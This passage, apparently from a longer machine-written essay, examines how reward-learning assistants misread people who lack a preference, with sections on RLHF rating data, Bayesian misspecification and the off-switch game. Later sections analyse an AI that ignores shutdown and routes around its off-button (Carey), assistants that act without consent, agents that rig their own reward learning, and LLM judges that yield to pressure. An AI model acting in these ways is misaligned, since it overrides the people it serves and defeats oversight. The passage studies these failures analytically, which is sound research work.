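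That figure is weak evidence that preferences are missing, because nearly all people with complete preferences would contradict themselves at least once if they made occasional mistakes. Suppose a participant has a definite preference in every comparison but reports it correctly only 92.4% of the time. Her two answers to the same question will differ 2 × 0.924 × 0.076 = 14% of the time. The chance that she never reverses herself in 40 comparisons is 0.86⁴⁰, or about 0.2%.

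The comparisons in which some people said "I don't know" were largely the same ones in which other people reversed their choices, with a correlation of about 0.8. This suggests that certain comparisons are hard for nearly everyone, but it doesn't show why. Under the Boltzmann formula, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, and they might be more likely to say "I don't know" in those cases too.

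Forcing people to choose seems to make their answers less coherent. Transitivity failed in 4.0% of the forced choices, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences people stated when they could give other answers. The gap was smaller, 4.0% against 3.3%, when the researchers also counted violations that involved indifference. An assistant has reason to avoid forced choices whichever view is right, because they add noise to the evidence about a hidden preference and also hide the fact that a preference is missing.

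Estimates of how common gaps are depend heavily on the method. Nielsen and Rigotti mention early experiments in which about 10% of people were undecided and another experiment in which 87% said they were unsure at least once. These studies may be measuring different things, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how often people lack preferences in general. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) instead look for gaps in the choices of a whole population. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, they show that such data can sometimes rule out the hypothesis that everyone has complete preferences, and they apply their method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. But Mara's assistant could not tell whether she lacks a preference just from knowing that some voters do.

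### Ratings of chatbots

Many companies train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators rate or compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the company trains the chatbot to produce replies the reward model scores highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether these judgments reflect preferences at all. In their notation, an annotator's hidden preference θ can be 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means the annotator has none. An annotator with no preference still has to give an answer, so a single answer can't show whether the annotator has a preference.

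They therefore propose four tests of consistency:

- **Time:** does the annotator rate the same item similarly on different occasions? If not, the annotator may have no attitude towards it.
- **Wording:** does the annotator rate the same content similarly when the words change? If not, the annotator may be constructing a preference from the words.
- **Order:** does the annotator's choice between two replies stay the same when they swap places? If not, the annotator may be answering carelessly.
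- **Related items:** does the annotator take a consistent position on different items that involve the same value? If not, the annotator may have no position or an unsettled one.

None of these tests can detect when annotators understand the question differently. If one annotator thinks "helpful" means informative and another thinks it means comforting, each can still give perfectly consistent answers.

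Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales: PRISM, in which people rated chatbots' replies, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were. They looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted two ratings as conflicting if they differed by at least 15 points. Ratings conflicted in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). Conflicts were common across annotators, with the median annotator giving conflicting ratings to 56% of their own similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

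In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical, yet the same person's ratings differed by 15 to 90 points. The researchers sorted these cases into four types:

- **Non-attitudes (25 cases, 57%):** the annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.
- **Constructed preferences (14 cases, 32%):** different considerations come to mind on different occasions. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.
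- **Measurement artefacts (4 cases, 9%):** the rating reflects a problem with the task, such as misreading. One person gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that merely repeated the question.
- **Genuine preferences (1 case, 2%):** the annotator has a real but unsettled view. One person gave 63 and then 85 to a reply that agreed with a political statement.

PluriHarms tested how wording affects people's ratings of how harmful a prompt is. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words, and people's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly more harmful, but in 8% of cases people rated it more than 15 points less harmful than the other.

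These inconsistencies don't cancel out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model. Part of the pattern may also come from the scale itself, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

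The study is good evidence that training data contain many answers with no stable preference behind them, but much weaker evidence about cases like Mara's. The researchers sorted the 44 cases by judgment, and one of their main criteria was whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the item. All 25 cases they classed as non-attitudes involved small talk, such as greetings and thanks, or factual questions. When an item involved contested values, the researchers could easily imagine a preference, so they were unlikely to call it a non-attitude. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical ratings.

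An unstable rating also doesn't show that someone lacks a preference between two options. A person may have no fixed idea of how many points a greeting deserves and still prefer a greeting to an insult every time. Consistent ratings are weak evidence that a preference exists, because an annotator who always sees the same wording may always construct the same answer. Since the researchers sorted only conflicting ratings, they can't say how many of the consistent ones were non-attitudes too.

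### Why behaviour is not enough

All these tests rely on assumptions about how preferences affect behaviour. A result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann shows that this is unavoidable.

Suppose the assistant knew what Mara would do in every possible situation. Call this complete description of her behaviour her policy, π. To explain it, the assistant needs a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which describes how she turns what she wants into actions. Any pair for which p(R) = π fits her behaviour perfectly. If Mara signs the consent form, for example, all of these explanations fit:

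- She wants the treatment and acts rationally.
- She wants to avoid the treatment and always does the opposite of what would get her what she wants.
- Every outcome has the same reward for her, and her planner produces the same actions whatever her reward function is.

More observations can't help, because the assistant already knows everything Mara would do. Armstrong proves that the assistant also can't dismiss the strange explanations as needlessly complicated, if complexity means the length of the shortest program that generates the pair. A short program can compute Mara's behaviour from the sensible explanation and then build the strange ones from that behaviour. The strange explanations are therefore at most a fixed amount more complex than the sensible one, however complex the sensible one is.

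In the third explanation, Mara is indifferent between all outcomes, which isn't the same as having no preference. But the argument also applies to missing preferences. An explanation in which she can't rank X and O, and chooses by some habit such as agreeing to whatever a doctor suggests, would fit the signed form just as well. What she says is also behaviour, so more than one explanation would fit even if she told the assistant "neither is better".

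Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether Mara has a preference. A defender who rejects all evidence of missing preferences because a hidden preference is always possible would also have to reject the assistant's evidence that she likes a certain brand of coffee. Both sides need some assumptions, such as that people usually mean what they say and choose better when they are better informed. These seem reasonable, and if they hold, Mara's report after weeks of careful thought is evidence, though not proof, that she has no preference.

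### An experiment on novel states

Gambles, headsets and chatbot replies are all fairly familiar. To test the three views on a novel state, researchers could recruit several hundred people who each have a willing brother or sister. They could offer each pair special glasses that let both siblings see and hear everything the other does for a month. The experiment might go like this:

1. The researchers randomly choose half the participants to answer questions about closeness, while the other half answer questions about privacy.
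2. Each participant then considers the glasses at a series of prices, from paying £500 for them to receiving £500 for wearing them. At each price, participants can accept, refuse, call the options equal, say they haven't worked out their preference, or say they have compared the options and neither is better.
3. Everyone then answers the questions that the other half received, reads accounts by earlier users and tries the glasses for a day.
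4. Participants go through the prices again after one month and after three. At the end, the researchers carry out one of each participant's answers at random, so that the answers have consequences.

The researchers would measure the range of prices over which each participant ranks neither option higher. They would also compare the average prices at which the two groups begin to accept the glasses. The three views predict different results:

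| View | Range of prices with no ranking | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| The preference exists but is unknown | Shrinks towards a single price | Disappears |
| The preference is missing | Stays wide | Disappears |
| Asking creates the preference | Shrinks towards a single price | Remains |

The researchers would also need to know how quickly the range shrinks when a hidden answer certainly exists. They could find out by including fictitious goods with values fixed in advance, like those that Delaney and colleagues used. If participants narrowed their range for those goods to a few pounds within a month, but their range for the glasses was still £200 wide after three months, it would be hard to argue that they only needed more time.

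A defender could still say that three months is too short. The trial day might also change what people want, so some participants should skip it. Each participant can start with only one set of questions, so the experiment could show that the questions shaped preferences in the group without showing which participants were affected. Participants take the glasses off after a month, so even a clear result would be weaker evidence about a permanent choice like Mara's.

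## What a Bayesian learner concludes when there is no preference

Mara's assistant can't run an experiment on hundreds of siblings. It has only her answers and a model built on the assumption that she has a preference, so it will infer one even if she has none.

Suppose she has no preference between the treatment (X) and staying as she is (O), and the assistant asks only forced-choice questions. When a question mentions closeness to her sister, she picks X 70% of the time. When it mentions thoughts she would hate anyone to see, she picks X 30% of the time. Suppose also, for simplicity, that her answers are independent. In practice, her early answers would probably influence her later ones, which would make the assistant's confidence even less justified.

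### A hundred answers

For a choice between two options, the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1 becomes the logistic function:

P(Mara picks X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Here d is the utility gap, u(X) − u(O). The assistant treats every possible value of d as a hypothesis and starts with no strong opinion about which is right, so its posterior centres on the value that makes her answers most probable. If she picks X in a share p of n answers, that value is

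d = ln(p / (1 − p)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

| Wording of the 100 questions | Times she picks X | Estimated gap | Standard error | The assistant's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 70 | +0.85 | 0.22 | She prefers the treatment |
| Privacy | 30 | −0.85 | 0.22 | She prefers to stay as she is |
| Half of each | 50 | 0 | 0.20 | She is about indifferent |

All three conclusions are false. After 100 questions about closeness, the assistant assigns a probability of more than 99.99% to Mara preferring the treatment. With 10,000 answers, the standard errors would shrink to about 0.02 but the estimates would stay the same, so more data would only make the assistant more confident in the same false conclusions.

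A gap of +0.85 predicts Mara's next answer about closeness as well as any number could. But the assistant is wrong to treat the gap as a measure of how much she prefers X, and to expect it to hold when somebody asks her about privacy.

The simpler assistant from the beginning, which had only two hypotheses, would be far more confident. It assumes her answers are right 80% of the time, so each yes multiplies its odds by 4 and each no divides them by 4. After seventy yeses and thirty noes, its odds are 4⁴⁰ to 1, or about 10²⁴ to 1.

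### Adding £1,000

An assistant that concludes Mara is indifferent is right that she prefers neither option, which makes this look like the most harmless of these conclusions. But the assistant must then also rank the treatment with £1,000 added (X+) above O, and more answers make it surer of this.

Suppose the assistant has learned that £1,000 is worth 0.1 to Mara on the same scale. After 100 evenly mixed answers about X and O, it is about 69% sure that she prefers X+ to O. After 10,000, it is practically certain, because 0.1 is then five standard errors. But Mara still can't rank X+ and O, so the answers have made the assistant practically certain of something false about a pair it never asked about.

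### The least bad hypothesis

Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its hypotheses matches the process that produced the data. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior still settles within a particular set of hypotheses as the data grow. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends this kind of result to very flexible models. The posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If Mara really picks X with probability q and a hypothesis gives it probability p, the divergence is

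D = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

This is zero when p equals q. Otherwise, it measures how much worse the hypothesis predicts each answer than the true probabilities do, on average.

With evenly mixed questions, a gap of 0 predicts 50% every time, and its divergence from Mara's real rates of 70% and 30% is 0.082. A gap of +0.85 has no divergence on the closeness questions but 0.339 on the privacy questions, which averages to 0.169. No single value does better than 0. After 100 answers, a gap of 0 fits about 6,000 times better than +0.85, so the assistant concludes that Mara is indifferent. A model that gave each wording its own rate would fit about 3,700 times better than a gap of 0, but Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the assistant's list, and that model isn't one of them.

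If every question is about closeness, the only error is in how the assistant interprets the gap. A gap of +0.85 then matches her answers exactly, so the model is correctly specified as a description of those answers.

A bad prior usually matters less as data accumulate, but Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that the effect of a bad likelihood generally doesn't fade. The posterior's intervals also no longer reliably show how far the estimate might be from even the best parameter value the model allows.

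When several hypotheses are equally bad, the posterior may never converge. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, imagine someone tossing a fair coin who considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60%. Neither fits better on average, but chance imbalances between heads and tails push the posterior to one extreme or the other. The posterior probability ends up between 1% and 99% only 27% of the time after 1,000 tosses, and less than 1% of the time after a million.

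The two-hypothesis assistant behaves like this if the wording of each question is random, since Mara then picks X half the time on average. If she says yes 52 times out of 100, the assistant is 99.6% sure that she wants the treatment. About three times in four, it ends up more than 99% sure of an answer, but which answer is a matter of chance. Adding a third hypothesis, that she is indifferent, would stop these swings but bring back the mistake about the £1,000.

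The blog post *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) describes a learner whose predictions start out exactly right and get worse as it sees data. The data come from an equal mixture of two bell curves, centred at −1 and +1, but the learner assumes there is only one curve, centred at one of those two points. As data come in, its estimate wanders erratically between −1 and +1 and rarely stays near the true average of 0. This can also happen with bigger models, and *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes an earlier result in which a model contains so many bad hypotheses that the posterior favours one or another of them forever.

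The least bad hypothesis can even reverse the preference that people's choices show on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four replies, a, b, c and d. People pick b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% and c over b 64%, a cycle that no logistic utility model can reproduce. Weighted by how often the chatbot gives each reply, the average log-odds of people's choices favour a and b over c and d, but the best-fitting reward function gives c and d the higher average score. The numbers are artificial, but such cycles could arise if each pair brought a different consideration to mind.

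### Two utilities that look like one

Mara's 70% and 30% were assumed. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) explains where such numbers might come from. In its version of the off-switch game, the robot first estimates the human's utility function from her choices between pairs of options.

The analysis begins with a human who has one utility function, u, and picks option X over option O with probability Φ((u(X) − u(O)) / (√2 × σ)). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, whose S-shaped curve is very similar to the logistic curve. The noise σ is the same for every pair and reflects her difficulty in telling similar options apart. She would decline to answer when two options seemed too close if she could, but she has to pick, so she sometimes picks the worse one.

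Then they give her two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, which may disagree. When she has to choose anyway, she combines them as w × u₁ + (1 − w) × u₂, but she has no fixed weight w. She draws a new one for each choice from a Beta distribution centred on t, and a larger value of s means that her weights vary less. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be X's advantage over O under each function. In their Lemma 4, Benavoli and colleagues prove that when s is large, she picks X with a probability of about

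Φ((tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ × |Δ₁ − Δ₂|)), where τ = √(t(1 − t) / s)

Suppose that X is better than O by 1.2 for closeness and worse by 1 for privacy, with t = 0.5 and s = 100:

1. Mara picks X whenever 1.2 × w is larger than 1 × (1 − w), which means whenever w is above about 0.455.
2. τ is √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, so most of her weights fall between 0.4 and 0.6.
3. X's average advantage is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1.
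4. The noise is 0.05 × 2.2 = 0.11, and Φ(0.1 / 0.11) is about 0.82.

She picks X about 82% of the time. None of her choices are mistakes, because neither option is better for her under both of her utility functions. But to the robot, she looks like someone with a single utility function who prefers X and chooses wrongly 18% of the time.

Unlike ordinary carelessness, this noise disappears when the two functions agree, so Mara always picks X+ over X, and it doesn't depend on how much is at stake. If both advantages were ten times smaller, she would still pick X 82% of the time, whereas the Boltzmann formula predicts that her choices would become nearly random. If s were 10,000, she would pick X almost every time because she habitually weighs things in the same way, and her missing preference would look like an overwhelming one.

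It is doubtful that t is Mara's real weight. She uses a weight only because she isn't allowed to decline, and t may depend on the question. If a question about privacy lowered t from 0.5 to 0.4, she would pick X only 13% of the time, and it is hard to believe that such a small shift in emphasis reveals a different true preference. If t were her real weight, applied a little unsteadily, the robot would be right that she prefers X, by 0.1. Benavoli and colleagues invite this reading when they describe t as the weight she intends to use.

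Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment methods are "flawed from the start" because annotators must always pick a reply. This goes further than the lemma, which describes what happens when people have to choose without a preference but not how often that happens. They propose letting people say that options are incomparable and giving the robot several utility functions.

### Choices that people don't recognise

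Companies use forced choices on a large scale to train chatbots. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when somebody changes their choices, and whether standard measures reveal the damage that wrong labels do to a reward model.

Fifty online annotators each picked the better chatbot reply in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, they then had to justify their choice on a page that showed the reply they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. The annotators missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never noticed any. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used choices between faces, participants missed 87% of the swaps.

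That doesn't mean 91% of the annotators' preferences were missing or 91% of real labels are wrong. In 34.5% of the swaps, people justified their choice by describing the reply they had actually picked, so they probably remembered their reason and overlooked what was on the page. Some people noticed but didn't object, including nine who let all four swaps pass and described the trick afterwards. The page also displayed only one reply, so people had to rely partly on memory to spot the swap. The best evidence for constructed preferences is the 21% of swaps in which people praised features of the reply they had rejected. In most of the rest, their justifications were too vague to match to either reply.

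Language models also have problems as judges. Wu asked 15 models from 2024 and 2025 to compare replies, then calmly and falsely told them they had picked the other one. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Some seemed to catch the false claim by rereading their own explanations. When Wu had the judges give only a choice, without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every false claim. Most models were much worse at resisting pressure. When Wu told them the other reply was better and they should reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

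Wu then trained reward models of two sizes on 160,800 comparisons, after randomly swapping the labels on up to half of them. In the smaller model, swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5. But the average difference between the scores of better and worse replies shrank much faster, which a company that tracked only accuracy could easily miss. The difference halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

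To test the effect of swapped labels, Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and had the reward models pick the best from larger and larger groups. A model trained on unaltered labels then scored the picks. When half the training labels were swapped, the picks were no better than random ones. Yet every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as the groups grew. The highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of two even if the scores are meaningless, so rising scores are no evidence that a reward model has learned what people want. The model trained on half-swapped labels had partly learned to rank replies by length.

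Random swaps only imitate missing preferences, because a swap reverses a label that Wu treats as correct, and someone without a preference has no correct label to reverse. If such people tossed a coin, half their labels would match the original ones, so swapping 16% of labels has the same effect as replacing about a third of them with coin tosses. But Mara's answers depend on the wording, so they might not cancel out as coin tosses do.

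Missing preferences would probably also be concentrated in difficult comparisons. Wu found that reward models learned almost nothing when the preferences were reversed in the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, while reversing the 30% with the clearest differences did much less harm. The result for close pairs is more relevant to missing preferences, but it exaggerates the damage they would do, because reversing every close comparison is worse than deciding each one at random.

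### Would a better model notice?

A defender of reward-uncertainty models can reply that these learners are too crude. A competent designer would allow for more realistic noise, or at least check whether the model fits. This would catch some of the mistakes.

Comparing the fitted model's predictions with the data, which is called a posterior predictive check, would catch the mixed wordings if the assistant recorded which one it used. Mara picks X in 35 of 50 questions about closeness and 15 of 50 about privacy. If her real rate were 50% for both, a difference that large would be four standard errors from zero. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* notes that sensible statisticians do this check but that it isn't part of Bayesian inference itself, so a designer would have to add it.

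The assistant could add a term, b, for the effect of the wording, making the gap d + b for questions about closeness and d − b for questions about privacy. Setting d = 0 and b = 0.85 then fits her answers exactly. But if the assistant still interprets d as her preference, it concludes that she is indifferent and makes the same mistake about the £1,000. The result also depends on which wordings the designer chooses. If the designer replaced the privacy question with a neutral one that gets 50%, d would be 0.42 and the assistant would conclude that she prefers the treatment.

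Asking about X+ as well would reveal another kind of misfit. Suppose the assistant collects 100 evenly mixed answers about each pair, and Mara picks X over O 50% of the time, X+ over O 50% and X+ over X 95%. The best-fitting single set of utilities puts X 0.66 below O and X+ 0.66 above it. It predicts that she will pick X+ over O 66% of the time, more than three standard errors from the observed 50%. This is in effect a small-improvement test, and it shows that the claim of indifference is false.

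However, a richer noise model could hide the misfit again. If the noise can differ between pairs, the assistant can fit Mara's choices nearly perfectly by supposing that she slightly prefers X+ to O and O to X but is extremely careless whenever O is involved. Lemma 4 suggests that the problem is general, because one utility function with the right noise for each pair can imitate two conflicting ones. Allowing more kinds of noise therefore makes it harder to detect a missing preference from the model's poor fit.

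Robotics researchers have tried to detect misfit directly. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that estimates β along with θ instead of fixing β in advance. If a person keeps pushing the arm closer to a table, and none of the robot's hypotheses includes distance to the table, the pushes look almost random under all of them. The robot then estimates a low β and learns less from the pushes. In a user study, people significantly preferred this robot for avoiding unintended learning.

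A version of this method would help with Mara's mixed answers. An assistant with only two hypotheses would estimate a β near zero and conclude that it had learned nothing from her answers, which is much better than being 99% sure of something false. But if the questions were only about closeness, it would estimate a β of about 0.85, as it might for someone who prefers the treatment and is slightly careless. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can mistake a missing hypothesis for slight noise, especially if it has many hypotheses, and that it can't tell whether its hypotheses or its model of human choice is at fault.

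They also assume that the person has a consistent preference ordering, so they take a low β to mean that the right hypothesis isn't on the list yet. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) has the robot learn a new hypothesis and add it to the list when β is low for all the existing ones. That makes sense if the person cares about the distance to a table. But if Mara has no preference, the hypothesis the assistant adds would also be wrong.

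The tests in Wu's study could detect even the reward models trained with 10% of labels swapped. But the tests require several trained models or a reference model known to be clean, and Wu notes that companies don't usually have these. The problem is worse when there is no preference, because there may be no correct labels for training a clean reference model.

Statisticians also use tempering, one of the repairs Jewson reviews. It raises the likelihood to a power below 1 so that each answer counts for less. With a power of 0.5, the standard error after 100 questions about closeness would rise from 0.22 to 0.31, but the assistant's estimate would still be +0.85.

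If the assistant asks Mara only about closeness, its model fits her answers perfectly, so checking them can't reveal the mistake. The assistant would also have to ask about privacy, but it has no reason to, because its model assumes she has a real preference and would answer both questions the same way.

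## How an assistant acts on a preference that does not exist

A false belief about Mara's preference does harm only when the assistant acts on it. The assistant has to decide whether to ask her questions before booking the treatment and, if so, how many and which ones.

### When approval carries no information

In the hotel example, Rob thought the booking's utility to Alice was equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking outright was worth 10 and deferring was worth 18. Suppose Mara's assistant believes the same about the treatment (X), with the utility of staying as she is (O) fixed at 0. Deferring is worth 18 only if Mara approves exactly when X is good for her, which would happen 60% of the time.

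Now suppose Mara has no preference but still approves 60% of the time, depending on how the assistant words the question or what she was thinking about that morning. Her approval no longer has any connection to the number the assistant is trying to learn. When she approves, X is still worth 10 on average, the same as before she spoke:

value of deferring = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

This is less than the 10 for booking at once. If the range were −60 to 40, X would be worth −10 on average, and deferring to a person who approves at random 40% of the time would be worth −4. Doing nothing would be worth 0, so the assistant would never mention the clinic.

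An assistant that trusts Mara's answers will therefore ask her, but its reason is mistaken. It values deferring 8 points above booking because it thinks she would refuse in the 40% of cases where X is worth −20 on average. If she has no preference, her refusal prevents no such loss, and the 8-point gain does not exist. An assistant that correctly believes her answers are uninformative loses this reason to ask and books the treatment. So the assistant with the more accurate view of her answers treats her worse. An assistant that thinks her answers are informative with probability m asks only if 18m + 6(1 − m) is at least 10, which requires m to be at least a third.

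The 10 is an average over hypotheses that each give Mara a definite utility for X. All of these hypotheses are false, so the average doesn't measure anything either. If the designer had chosen a range from −60 to 40, the average would have been −10, and no fact about Mara makes one range more accurate than the other.

### When refusals look like mistakes

Few designers would build an assistant that ignores people's answers from the start. It is more likely to stop trusting them after Mara has contradicted herself many times. As the previous section explained, a person with two conflicting utility functions who has to choose anyway looks like someone with one utility function who makes errors. Proposition 1 of Benavoli and colleagues describes when a robot should defer to such a person:

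| | The robot is certain of her utilities | The robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never makes mistakes | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| She sometimes makes mistakes | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on how uncertain the robot is and how often she errs |

A robot that is certain of a human's preferences expects to do better by choosing the best option itself than by deferring to a human who makes errors. If the human picks X with probability p, deferring is worth p × u(X) + (1 − p) × u(O), which lies between the two utilities and is therefore below the larger one. In the earlier example, X had an average advantage of 0.1 and Mara picked it 82% of the time. A robot that took 0.1 as her true preference would value deferring at 0.082 and booking at 0.1, so it would book.

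Benavoli and colleagues conclude that robots must represent their uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that learned a single best estimate from 30 noisy choices never deferred. But representing uncertainty does not guarantee that an assistant will defer. After 100 questions about closeness, Mara's assistant estimated that she preferred X by 0.85, with a standard error of 0.22. It would expect her to refuse about 30% of the time and treat nearly every refusal as a mistake. Booking is then worth 0.85 and deferring about 0.60, so it would sign her up for a permanent treatment without asking again.

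That calculation assumes that Mara is as careless with a consent form as with the hundredth question about her sister. A sensible designer might assume that she takes more care when it matters, which would restore some of the value of deferring. More care would help if she has a preference and sometimes misreports it, but it can't make her approval more informative about a preference she doesn't have.

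Neth reaches a similar result by supposing that Alice's signal is sometimes misleading, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is lying to herself. When the hotel's utility ranges from −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40. If Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Rob should therefore book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. With the earlier range from −40 to 60, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε by the same reasoning, and the threshold rises to about 31%. If Mara gives the minority answer 30% of the time and her assistant treats this as an error rate, deferring is worth 10.2, barely more than the 10 for booking.

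Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore unreliable answers when his prior is reasonable, but points out that the off-switch game was supposed to keep people safe without anyone having to specify the right prior. No prior over complete rankings is right for Mara. Letting the assistant hear her answer before it decides doesn't solve the problem, because it may book anyway. With an error rate of 2%, for example, Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said.

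In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) considers an AI that may have a mistake in its reward function. The AI can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on θ. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes it think the risky option is worth 2 or 54. It then takes the risky option whatever the human says, even if she tells it to shut down. In 5% of games, the error coincides with the bad value of θ. These games contribute −2.5 to the expected total, and the other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the human's expected total is negative however she plays.

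The off-switch guarantee fails here because it assumes the AI's posterior is correct. Carey's AI has an incorrect posterior that won't converge on the truth. A programmer could fix that AI's sign error, but if Mara has no preference, there is no correct θ for the assistant's posterior to converge on.

Carey also considers an AI that has to shut down when told, whatever it believes. This raises the value of the game to 0.9. A rule like this suits Mara's case better than an incentive to defer, because it doesn't require her "no" to be informative. But the AI still has a reason to avoid situations where she could say no, and in one version of the game it takes a route around the shutdown button.

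### Too many questions and too few

Suppose the assistant can ask Mara more questions before it acts, and asking has no downside. It then has no reason to stop while it thinks another answer might change its decision. After 100 evenly mixed answers, its estimate of her preference is 0, with a standard error of 0.2, and learning the exact value would be worth about 0.08 to it. After 10,000 such answers, that value falls to 0.008, but it never reaches zero. The assistant could therefore keep asking for the rest of her life to find out whether her preference is positive or negative.

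An assistant with only two hypotheses will eventually stop asking Mara questions and be sure of a preference she doesn't have. Suppose it assumes her answers are right 80% of the time and stops once it is 98% sure, which happens when one answer is three ahead of the other. For someone with a definite preference who answers correctly 80% of the time, it would need about five questions on average. If the wording varies randomly and Mara says yes half the time, it would need nine. It would be just as sure about her, but its conclusion would depend on chance. Needing nine questions is only weak evidence that she has no preference, because people with real preferences sometimes need nine too. If every question were about closeness, the assistant would need about six and would conclude that she wants the treatment about 93% of the time.

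A designer could penalise questions so that the assistant doesn't pester people, but this also weakens its reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues show that if messages are penalised, a robot that is certain of a person's utilities never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. They advise people who want to keep control not to penalise messages. That is good advice when the answers teach the robot something, but Mara would have to choose between an assistant that keeps asking her about a preference she doesn't have and one that eventually stops checking.

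The problem gets stranger if an answer creates the preference. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) imagine a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. Banking earns a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker", and medicine earns 1 if the answer is "doctor". They trained simulated agents on a small grid with separate squares for the mother, the father, some money and a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1.

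In one version, the agent knew that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct, so the best plan was to go straight to the money for a total of 9.9. But the agent walked to its mother first and got 9.5, because banking counted as its goal only once she said so.

In another version, both parents would say "doctor". The agent knew this too, but it was formally still unsure as long as it asked neither of them, so it could count half of the reward for banking. It went directly to the money, expecting a reward of 4.9, but earned −0.1 by the parents' standard.

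An assistant that treated Mara's answers this way might ask her about closeness even though it could already predict her reply, because it needed her to say yes. It might also avoid asking about privacy because it could predict that reply too.

### Which learning processes an AI can steer

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would prevent this. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the AI learns about the reward only by learning facts about the world that its own actions can't change. Formally, there must be a rule that gives the probability of each reward function R in each possible environment μ, such that for every history h of actions and observations,

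P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The sum runs over all environments. The AI can learn from the history which environment it is in, but the history has no other effect on R. For example, if the child's parents always agree, asking either one reveals the same fact.

A process is unriggable if the AI can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with, even though it may not know what it will learn. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The child's process is riggable if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", because the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

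A process can also be unriggable and still open to manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which colour it plays, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it wants the other side to win. Either way, there is a 50% chance that its goal will be for white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

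If Mara has an unknown preference, that preference can be the fact that makes the assistant's learning uninfluenceable. If she has none, the only relevant facts are how she would answer different questions. Suppose her answer determines what counts as her preference, and she chooses the treatment 70% of the time when asked about closeness and 30% when asked about privacy. On the earlier scale, X is worth 1 if she wants it and −1 if she doesn't, and O is worth 0. The assistant then expects a reward of 0.7 from asking about closeness and 0.3 from asking about privacy, so it asks about closeness.

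That choice depends on where the designer set zero on the reward scale. If X is worth 0, and O is worth 1 when Mara wants to stay as she is and −1 when she doesn't, the expected rewards are 0.3 for closeness and 0.7 for privacy. The assistant now asks about privacy, although Mara would answer both questions as before.

A riggable process can lead an AI to accept a certain loss under every reward function it is considering. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 point whatever the child's career, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available from medicine.

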